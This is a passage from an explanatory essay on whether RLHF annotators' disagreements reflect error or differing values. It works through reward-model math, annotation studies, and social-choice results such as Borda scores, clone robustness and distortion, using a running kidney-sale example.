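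Before any of this, both sides would have to agree on what counts as a defect in someone's thinking, so that neither could explain away an unwelcome result. Nadia and Tom could each be asked to state the other's position so well that the other's allies couldn't tell the difference, which would be a decent and neutral test of understanding. A gap that stayed at 2 after all this might still close next year if somebody thought of a better argument. But anyone who insisted that the disagreement was merely unresolved ought to be able to say what Nadia or Tom was still missing.

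## When people disagree about an AI's answers, is it error or a difference in values?

Companies that train chatbots also collect people's judgements about values, in conditions much further from ideal than those of the weekend in Dallas. They pay people to compare answers, usually one prompt at a time, and have to decide what to do when those people disagree.

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its steps:

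1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They train it further on good answers written by people, so that it follows instructions.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person paid to judge them) picks the better of two. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. It is usually another language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, which is the answer's score.
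4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. Without the penalty, it might drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, the chance of choosing A is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score would not change them. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

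Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to sell a kidney to pay off a debt. Answer A says that such sales exploit the poor. Answer B says that people may do what they like with their own bodies, and explains the risks. Seven of ten annotators, including Nadia, choose A, and three, including Tom, choose B. If these were the only data, the best-fitting difference in scores would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which gives A a 70% chance of being chosen.

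Now suppose all ten annotators are undecided, and each would choose A on seven days out of ten. They would typically produce the same seven-to-three vote, and so the same scores. The formula can't distinguish two groups with firm and opposite views from one group that wavers.

Liu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. It therefore treats Tom's choice as a chance departure from a standard he shares with Nadia. Some researchers multiply the difference in scores by each annotator's reliability, β. An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β nearly always chooses the higher-scoring answer. If every annotator's β rose without limit, they would all agree, except on answers with equal scores. This version of the model therefore builds in convergence, because becoming more reliable means following the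 same shared scores more closely.

### Is this the cognitivist's picture?

A cognitivist also thinks that Nadia and Tom can't both be right, and may compare them to Enoch's Joan and John, who got different results from the same calculation. But the scores depend on what annotators choose, and for a moral realist the truth about selling kidneys doesn't. If seven annotators share a prejudice, the reward model will learn it. The formula implies that each annotator is more likely than not to choose the better answer, so a large majority could be wrong only through very bad luck, whereas a cognitivist can believe that most people were wrong about slavery for centuries.

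The formula requires annotators to share a standard, but the standard doesn't have to be true, and annotators don't need to have beliefs about a moral fact. The scores could instead measure how much people want a chatbot to give each answer. A non-cognitivist who thought that everyone had the same basic attitudes could use the formula too, and treat Tom's choice as a slip.

### What are annotators supposed to be doing?

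Whether Tom has made a mistake depends partly on what his job was. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of that job: extension, evidence and authority.

On the *extension* account, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. Tom is right if he chose what the developers would have chosen, and they can overrule him if he didn't. Coyne finds this account in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which says "we are aligning to our preferences". OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Extension does need a fact for annotators to be right about, but only a fact about what the developers think.

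On the *evidence* account, annotators help developers find something out. This may be a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. An annotator who disagrees with the rest is then probably wrong, provided the others are competent and judge independently, although he might be right if he is the only pharmacist among them. Developers may instead want to know what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Dissent is then part of the answer. If three people in ten are offended and developers record only that the majority isn't, they lose some of the information they wanted.

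On the *authority* account, annotators decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature. There need not be any fact for them to be right about. Tom was outvoted, which doesn't show that he was mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. He thinks the group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers must have agreed to accept its decisions.

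Developers often check the quality of their data by measuring how much annotators agree. This makes sense if annotators are extending the developers' judgement or reporting independent facts, but much less sense if they are there to represent the public, because removing those who disagree then excludes part of the public.

Only the evidence account, applied to independent facts, matches a realist's view of moral disagreement. Developers who used it for the question about kidneys would have to assume that there is a moral fact and that annotators are fairly good at detecting it. Coyne advises against the evidence account where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, and says that choosing an account is in effect a metaethical question. A realist would reply that an independent standard does settle the question about kidneys, whether or not people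 agree.

Developers may not have to resolve whether a disagreement is an error or a difference in values. A realist can still want a representative group to decide what chatbots say, because nobody has been able to show the other side which answer is true. Coyne recommends using authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, although he accepts that there is a fact about who won.

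Annotators often can't tell whether to choose the answer that best fits company policy, the one most people would accept, or the one the system should give. Tom might choose A by the first two standards and B by the third. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this partly explain why annotators agree so little. Two people with the same values could disagree because one guessed at company policy and the other gave her own opinion.

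### Where does the disagreement come from?

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces annotators' disagreements to the material they judge, the design of the task and the annotators themselves, and warns that these sources interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read the same ambiguous sentence differently. So any division of disagreements by cause will be approximate.

The most detailed attempt to answer this question, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), examined ordinary requests to chatbots. It used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with more than 10,000 pairs of answers and several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labelled their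 causes, often more than one.

Annotators' carelessness seems to explain a minority of the disagreements. Mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Not all of these disagreements came from annotators' mistakes, since one annotator may have missed an invented fact while another noticed it and thought it unimportant.

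*Ambiguous prompts* played a part in 20% and 22%. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the database in the first person, and the other displayed a command line ready for instructions. Annotators who disagreed about these answers might have disagreed only about what the user meant, which the user could have clarified in another sentence.

The most common causes were matters of taste. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and layout in 20% and 32%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than error. That seems right, but someone who prefers short answers doesn't usually think other people ought to prefer them too, so the study isn't evidence that annotators' moral values conflict. The percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only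 moderately with one another about what had caused each disagreement.

Conflicts of value are easiest to see in disagreements about when a chatbot should refuse a request. When one user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said there were none and the other listed some. In the MultiPref dataset, 16% of the sampled disagreements involved refusals on safety grounds, and 20% involved differences between two ways of refusing. In HelpSteer2, both figures were zero. So the amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on what users asked. Even the annotators who disagreed about pets may have differed over a fact, such as whether hitting a dog makes it aggressive.

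Whether a disagreement reflects error or a difference in values also depends on the answers themselves. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. They made sure the answers reflected contrasting values. For example, a person struggling with a loss might want to hear about the support of their faith or prefer secular comfort. In every country, preferences clustered around a balanced position, but a substantial number of people favoured each combination of values the researchers measured, including traditional and secular ones.

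When 21 language models were given the same prompts in English, all of them favoured secular answers and self-expression, and most sets of four answers from one model included no traditional answer. A devout annotator and an atheist who see only secular answers can disagree about little besides length and layout. Ordinary datasets therefore probably understate how much people's values differ.

However, the devout annotator may be happy for the atheist to get a secular answer. Developers could then satisfy both by fitting a separate reward model to each person's choices, which would leave no disagreement in attitude. Nadia's case is different because she objects to the chatbot telling *other people* that they may sell their kidneys.

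Annotators can also appear to disagree because they have to choose one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. Two annotators might accept both years but choose different ones if they could pick only one. For each prompt in the study, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three answers was acceptable. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

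That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants called 65% of all the answers acceptable. If they had done so at random, we would expect about 80% of the prompts to have more than one answer with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, the less popular answer won support because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. The study is small, but its method is useful because it lets annotators record a preference for one answer without rejecting the other.

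*Unstable preferences* are a further problem, because an annotator may disagree with herself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the same person scored the same or similar material more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another saw two wordings of the same request, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0.

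In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion to report, and 14 (32%) as *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Four seemed to come from confusion or inattention, and one from a real but unsettled view. The researchers were looking only at inconsistent annotations, so these percentages don't apply to annotations overall. In a second dataset, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points when the wording of a prompt changed but its meaning didn't.

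Constructed preferences were especially common where values were involved. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and, on another occasion, 54. Perhaps she found the answer balanced one time and evasive the other. She may not have decided how much she values candour, so the inconsistency isn't quite an error. Nadia also changed her verdicts when Tom's questions brought new considerations to mind. If many annotators' judgments shift in this way, a vote of seven to three may partly reflect what they happened to notice, and a second vote might go differently.

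None of these studies measures how much disagreement comes from differences in values. Together they suggest that the share is small for ordinary requests and larger for questions about harm, religion or politics. Annotators' preferences also seem least stable on those questions.

### Can developers trust the more reliable annotators?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the scores of two answers about as widely when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed. When the researchers used the difference in scores to predict which pairs were contested, treating a small difference as a sign of disagreement, they did slightly worse than chance.

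Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose to deal with disagreement by working out which annotators to trust. They assume that each pair of answers has a "latent true preference", which may be for A, for B or a tie. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the true preference for each pair from the annotators' choices.
2. Estimate how often each annotator's choices match the true preferences, and what kinds of mistake each one tends to make.
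3. Use these results to estimate the true preferences again, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.
5. Train the language model most strongly on pairs where reliable annotators agree, less strongly on contested pairs, and not at all on pairs that come out as ties.

This can improve results. One small model trained on MultiPref saw its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rise from 43.7% to 46.6%. If some annotators are tired or careless, it makes sense to give them less weight.

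But the method has no independent check on who is right. Suppose ten annotators each judge 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs, one answer is plainly better, and each annotator picks it 90% of the time. The other 20 pairs are about matters like selling kidneys, and the same seven annotators always choose one way while the other three always choose the opposite. If the majority's choices count as correct, each member of the majority scores 92% and each member of the minority scores 72%. The minority are just as careful as the rest, but they get lower scores because their values are different.

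Their lower reliability then makes the contested pairs look less contested. The majority gets 70% of the votes on those pairs when all votes count equally, and 75% when votes are weighted by reliability. The estimate of the true preference favours the majority's answer far more strongly, by odds of more than a million to one if we ignore ties and treat each annotator's mistakes as independent.

The assumption of independence fails here. Seven accurate people who judge separately are very unlikely all to make the same mistake, so the odds would be reasonable for seven thermometer readings. But the three dissenters always dissent together and on the same topic, which careless people rarely do. The method gives each annotator one set of error rates for all topics, so it can't represent someone who is reliable about medicine but differs from the majority about what people may do with their bodies.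 Liu and colleagues similarly criticize giving each annotator a single β.

This should worry realists as much as anyone. If seven slaveholders and three abolitionists had judged answers about slavery, the method would have rated the abolitionists as less reliable.

Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, and they tested the method only on judgements of helpfulness. They also give contested pairs less weight. With their preferred setting, each contested pair in the example would count about two-thirds as much as a unanimous one. But the language model would still learn to give the majority's answer, though less strongly.

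The higher test scores also cannot show that the minority lost nothing. In Arena-Hard, another language model judges the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave that test's judging instructions to a language model and found that it picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. Because disagreement made so little difference to the judgments, the test is unlikely to give a method a lower score for removing it.

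Selecting annotators for consistency might also favour strict people over thoughtful ones. In the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. They may be right, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

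### What data would tell error from a difference in values?

To find out whether Tom has a settled view, developers could show him the same pair a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order or the prompt reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks like these, and note that widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same answer by the same person. The checks would reveal random choices and passing moods, but not a stable misunderstanding, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "reassuring". To detect that, developers would also have to ask annotators what they thought the question meant.

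Developers also need many judgements from each person and many people for each prompt. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, partly meets this need. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Developers could use such data to check whether people who agree with Tom about kidneys also agree with him about paid drug trials and dangerous sports, but not about how best to explain photosynthesis. If so, these people are more likely to share a principle than to be careless.

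They might also share a false belief because they all read the same misleading article about the safety of surgery. To test for this, developers could include questions on the same topic that have known answers, such as how often people die from giving a kidney. If Tom's side does as well on these as Nadia's, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. Annotators' reasons, which Community Alignment includes for 44% of its comparisons, would also help. Developers can check a reason like "hardly any sellers come to harm", but not one like "people own their bodies".

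The most direct test is to correct the facts and ask again. If Tom switches to answer A when he learns how sellers fare, his first choice rested on an error, and developers should replace it with his second. If he doesn't switch, they can ask whether he finds A acceptable and whether he would mind the chatbot giving it to other people. If he wouldn't mind, he may only have a preference about what he himself reads. If he would mind, and has given the same answer for the same reason every time, developers have good grounds for treating his choice as a difference in values and none for marking him as unreliable, though they still wouldn't know whether the difference was permanent.

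## What does a single learned objective do with disagreement that remains?

Suppose developers run those checks and conclude that Nadia's side and Tom's side have different values. If they still fit one reward model to everyone's choices, each answer gets a single score, which settles the dispute one way or another. Fitting the model therefore amounts to applying an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that uses this theory to find out which rule developers are applying and where it goes wrong.

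### Reward learning as a Borda count

An answer's *Borda score* is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns differences in score into chances of being chosen, ranks answers in the same order as their Borda scores, even when annotators disagree and the model has no information about who made which choice. This ranking rule is close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. The main step in the proof appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

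The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the model predicts that an answer wins less often, averaged over its rivals, than it really does. Raising its score would then improve the fit. If the model predicts too many wins, lowering the score would improve it.
2. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score.
3. The predicted average rises with the score, because a higher-scoring answer has a better predicted chance against any given rival.
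4. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

The theorem concerns a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, where every answer is compared against the same pool of rivals. It also assumes that developers can give each answer any score without affecting the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a penalty on large scores, which changes the scores but not their order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

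Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should let people sell their kidneys, and it produces three answers: (A) the law should forbid all sales, (B) people should be free to sell to the highest bidder, and (C) a public fund should buy kidneys and give them out by medical need. Nadia and 55% of annotators rank A first, C second and B third. Tom and the other 45% rank C first, B second and A third.

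A beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45, and everybody prefers C to B. The Borda scores are:

- A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- C: (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725
- B: (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225

The reward model therefore scores C highest, although most annotators prefer A to C. If we set A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for C and −0.99 for B. These scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer C to A and 73% prefer A to B, but the actual figures are 45% and 55%. The two errors cancel out, so A's average is still right.

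This result can be defended, since every annotator ranks C first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with narrower but stronger support. They also report the standard criticism that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(s × score), where s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot gave A and C equally often before training, it would give C about 1.7 times as often as A afterward when s is 1, and about 200 times as often when s is 10. How much of the disagreement survives in the chatbot's answers therefore depends heavily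 on the strength of the penalty, which need not reflect how many people hold each view.

### What happens if developers use majority votes?

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers in many well-known projects collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the rest as noise. In the kidney example, this leaves three labels: A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B. A reward model fitted to these labels puts A first.

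This is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two, C beats one and B beats none. So the same feedback yields two different objectives, one favouring a public fund and the other a ban. The difference comes from a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

Both methods discard information. Majority labels treat a 55 to 45 vote the same as a unanimous one, so everyone's preference for C over B counts for no more than A's narrow lead over C. The Borda score keeps the margins but averages them, so C's large win over B makes up for its loss to A.

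### Why do near-duplicate answers matter?

C wins the Borda count only because it gets points for beating B. If developers had compared just A and C, A would have won by 55 to 45. No annotator likes B best, and nobody's view of A or C depends on it, but including it changes which answer the chatbot learns to give.

Rewording an answer can have the same effect. Suppose a language model writes ten versions of A, one of B and one of C, and annotators have no preference among the versions of A. Each version of A then wins half its comparisons with the other nine and 55% of those with B and C, an average of 50.9%. C wins 45% of its comparisons with the versions of A and all of those with B, an average of 50%. So A now comes out ahead, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

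In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a method as robust if adding an answer similar enough to an existing one hardly changes any of the rewards. They prove that standard reward learning isn't robust, even when the data match the population's preferences exactly. In a small demonstration, they had a language model describe Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance scored highest at first, but after near-duplicates were added, those that mentioned art did. They acknowledge that the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens with real annotators.

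Their remedy is to give less weight to answers from crowded regions. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They prove that this makes reward learning robust if annotators value similar answers similarly. But developers have to decide which answers are possible and how to measure the distance between them. In the kidney example, C wins if B gets more than a tenth of the total weight, and A wins if it gets less. Someone who considers B, a free market in organs, a fringe view might give it a twentieth, while someone who considers it one of three basic positions might give it a third. Choosing a prior for moral claims raised the same difficulty, because the result depended on which views were on the list.

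The problem also arises outside training. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous replies they prefer, also fits Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the site's ranking can depend heavily on which chatbots it pairs, and that it pairs new and highly ranked ones more often.

### Can comparisons show how strongly people feel?

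A choice between two answers shows which one an annotator prefers, but not by how much. Suppose every annotator scores the first answer 0.405 higher than the second. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they will choose it 60% of the time. Now suppose 82% of annotators score the first answer 1 point higher and the other 18% score it 5.7 points lower. The 82% choose it about 73% of the time and the 18% almost never do, so it again receives 60% of all choices.

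The average difference is +0.405 in the first population and 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 5.7 = −0.21 in the second. Developers who wanted the answer with the higher average score would have to pick the first answer for the first population and the second answer for the second population, but their data would look the same in both cases.

More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no procedure can always rank answers by their average value, however many comparisons it has. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, even with only two annotators and two answers, any estimate of the average scores can be wrong by any amount. Both results assume that the procedure pools everyone's choices without tracking who made them.

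Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford to go.

Reward learning does rank answers by their average value if each answer's value to a particular person equals that average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and equally spread for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition, because people's need for information about the grants varies far more than their need for the chatbot's other advice.

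Developers could try to measure strength of feeling by asking each person many questions. If the formula is right about individuals, someone who chooses one answer 99% of the time must score it much higher than someone who chooses it 60% of the time. But Tom might pick the shorter of two answers every time without minding much which one he gets, so consistent choices don't always reflect strong feeling. Halpern and colleagues mention attempts to use the time people take to choose. This could help, although people can also be quick to answer questions that don't matter to them.

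Even a perfect measure of how strongly people feel wouldn't settle whether strength of feeling ought to count. Hare thought it should. If his fanatic and the family of four voted on whether to expel the family, the fanatic would lose four to one, whether the strength of his desire was 6 or 60. At 60, though, Hare would have to side with him. Some people will think it's an advantage that comparisons hide the difference between 6 and 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

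### Can the reward reverse a unanimous preference?

If everyone prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model will score the preferred answer higher. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing one answer's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restriction can make the scores contradict a unanimous preference. The proof concerns models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, so training adjusts only the weights. The result covers Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other fitting methods, and it holds even if developers know every annotator's complete ranking.

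Their construction uses six answers. Suppose the model records how strongly each answer opposes kidney sales and how clear it is. Nadia's side, now 60% of annotators, gives opposition a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 4. Tom's side gives opposition a weight of −1 and clarity a weight of 0.

| Answer | Opposition | Clarity | Score for Nadia's side | Score for Tom's side | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
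| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everybody prefers answer 6 to answer 5. Nadia's side prefers it because it is a little clearer, and Tom's side because it leans slightly towards allowing sales. But the reward model has to use the same two weights for all fifteen pairs, and annotators split 60 to 40 on the other fourteen. The best-fitting weights are about 0.22 for opposition and 0.09 for clarity, so answer 6 loses more for its lean towards sales than it gains for clarity, and it scores below answer 5.

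The failure matters even though the reversal is tiny and annotators are rarely unanimous, because respecting a unanimous preference is a minimal requirement that every standard voting rule meets when it is free to output any ranking. The assumption of fixed features is a more important limitation, because developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) found the same failure in richer kinds of reward model.

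Majority labels would fix the example in the table, because some weights reproduce the majority's whole ranking, but they don't fix every case. Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce every majority verdict, so the model has to reverse at least one. A rule that uses only majority labels treats a unanimous verdict the same as one that 51% support, so it may reverse the unanimous one. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. It first excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, then fills each place in turn with the answer that beats the most rivals, as far as the features allow.

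### How much can reward learning lose?

Because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, no rule can be sure of finding the answer with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues measure how far short a rule can fall by dividing the best achievable average by the average the rule achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the rule's *distortion*. A rule with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the best achievable average.

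They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that developers have unlimited comparisons. They also assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

When each annotator makes only one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

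(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose that about 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Each pair of answers then splits the annotators evenly, so the data contain no clue about which answer is special. But its average value is about 0.025, while that of every other answer is about 0.01.

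The ratio exaggerates this loss, because all the averages are close to 0 and the difference is only 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1. Giving everyone the same scale is also a substantial assumption, because it limits how much any one person's feelings can count. Some would call that limit fair, while others would say it ignores the people with the most at stake.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the Borda rule, and so of unrestricted reward learning, is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. When β is large, this distortion is between about β and β²/4, while the best possible is about β/2. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without reducing them to a single score, achieves the best possible distortion.

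The guarantee gets much worse once developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour. In the worst case, distortion grows exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot rarely gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest badly, so the chatbot has to choose between two answers whose scores are unreliable. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) re-examine this result for rewards that developers clip at some maximum, and focus on the mismatch between the training data and what the chatbot produces. Their subtitle calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner". So the exponential loss is probably more a reason to compare the kinds of answers the chatbot actually gives than to abandon reward learning.

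All these bounds measure a rule by the average value it delivers, which is a contested aim. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first. A single comparison from each person can't distinguish a population where nobody minds which answer they get from one where two halves want opposite things, because annotators might split evenly in both.

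### What if the disagreement is error, and what if it is permanent?

If annotators share one standard and depart from it only through random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, reward learning recovers that standard given enough comparisons.

The votes on the three kidney answers can't have arisen this way. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, the formula implies that B and C have the same score, so annotators should split evenly between them, but everybody prefers C to B. Developers can therefore sometimes tell from the data alone that random slips don't explain a disagreement. That wouldn't show that the two sides have different values, since everyone on Tom's side might share a false belief, and averaging their votes with other people's wouldn't remove that error.

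Even if all the disagreement is error, cognitivists need a theory of how people go wrong before they can choose a rule. On the Bradley–Terry theory, people make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other, and the best-fitting scores put C first. Suppose instead that every judgement has the same chance of being right, a little better than half, whichever pair it concerns. Then the ranking most likely to be true is the one that agrees with the most judgements, which is A, C, B. Cognitivists can't choose between these theories of error just by holding that there is a truth about kidney sales.

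If the disagreement is permanent, there is no shared standard for the scores to recover. The learned order in the kidney example is C, A, B, but no one on either side ranks the answers that way. Gölz and colleagues say that the reward represents a "mythical user". It gives a single ranking for everyone, as if people's values had converged, but Nadia and Tom still want what they wanted before. This ranking is hardly a compromise in the ordinary sense. The union and the company that went to arbitration had each agreed to accept the ruling, but most annotators have never heard of the Borda rule and so haven't agreed to accept its result.

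People who disagree permanently may also have a reason to mislead the developers. Annotators who share a standard and want the chatbot to meet it gain nothing by lying about which answer they think is better. But if two thirds of Nadia's side pretended to prefer B to C, C's Borda score would drop from 0.725 to about 0.54, and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda rule is well known for rewarding such tactics. Developers who treated every disagreement as error might never suspect this lying.

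Non-cognitivism doesn't select a rule either. Even if there is no moral truth, it doesn't follow that the majority should decide. "The majority should decide" is itself a value judgement, and on Stevenson's account people can disagree in attitude about it as they can about poor relief. Nadia can defend A because most people prefer it to anything else on offer, and Tom can defend C because nobody ranks it last. Both principles are respectable, though each happens to favour the side of the person using it, and no further fact about how people voted will decide between them.

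A realist can say that one of these principles is correct. But that would be a truth about fair procedure, which doesn't follow from the truth about whether kidney sales are wrong. Two realists who are both sure that the sales are wrong can still disagree about whether a vote should decide what a chatbot says.

Ge and colleagues evaluate rules against a list of requirements. This can narrow the choice if people with different values accept the same requirements. Nadia and Tom would probably agree that the result should respect unanimous preferences and shouldn't depend on how many ways someone has phrased an answer. But respect for unanimity can't decide between A and C, because both the Borda and Copeland rules satisfy it when the reward is unrestricted. Another requirement is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should choose that ranking. That requirement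 would favor A, and Tom could reject it for that reason. He and Nadia might find it easier to agree on a rule before anybody had counted the votes, though each could probably guess which side was larger.

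## Which training methods depend on agreement, and which do without it?

Nadia and Tom quarrel over voting rules because a single objective has to represent them both. Some researchers hope to avoid such quarrels by finding values both sides would accept, which works only if people's values converge far enough. Others ask people to agree only on a procedure for setting the rules. A few methods are designed to leave the disagreement unresolved.

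### Acting where idealised wishes agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what an AI far more capable than any human should be built to do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would not simply hand him box A, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. He proposed that the AI predict what everybody would want if they:

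- knew more;
- thought faster and better;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes their influence on one another.

It would then act on the wishes that people shared.

The third condition goes beyond information and good reasoning. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would discount Fred's wish to kill because it conflicts with his own ideal. Fred's volition therefore resembles Smith's fully rational self. But Yudkowsky needed agreement only among human beings, whereas Smith in 1994 needed it among all possible rational agents.

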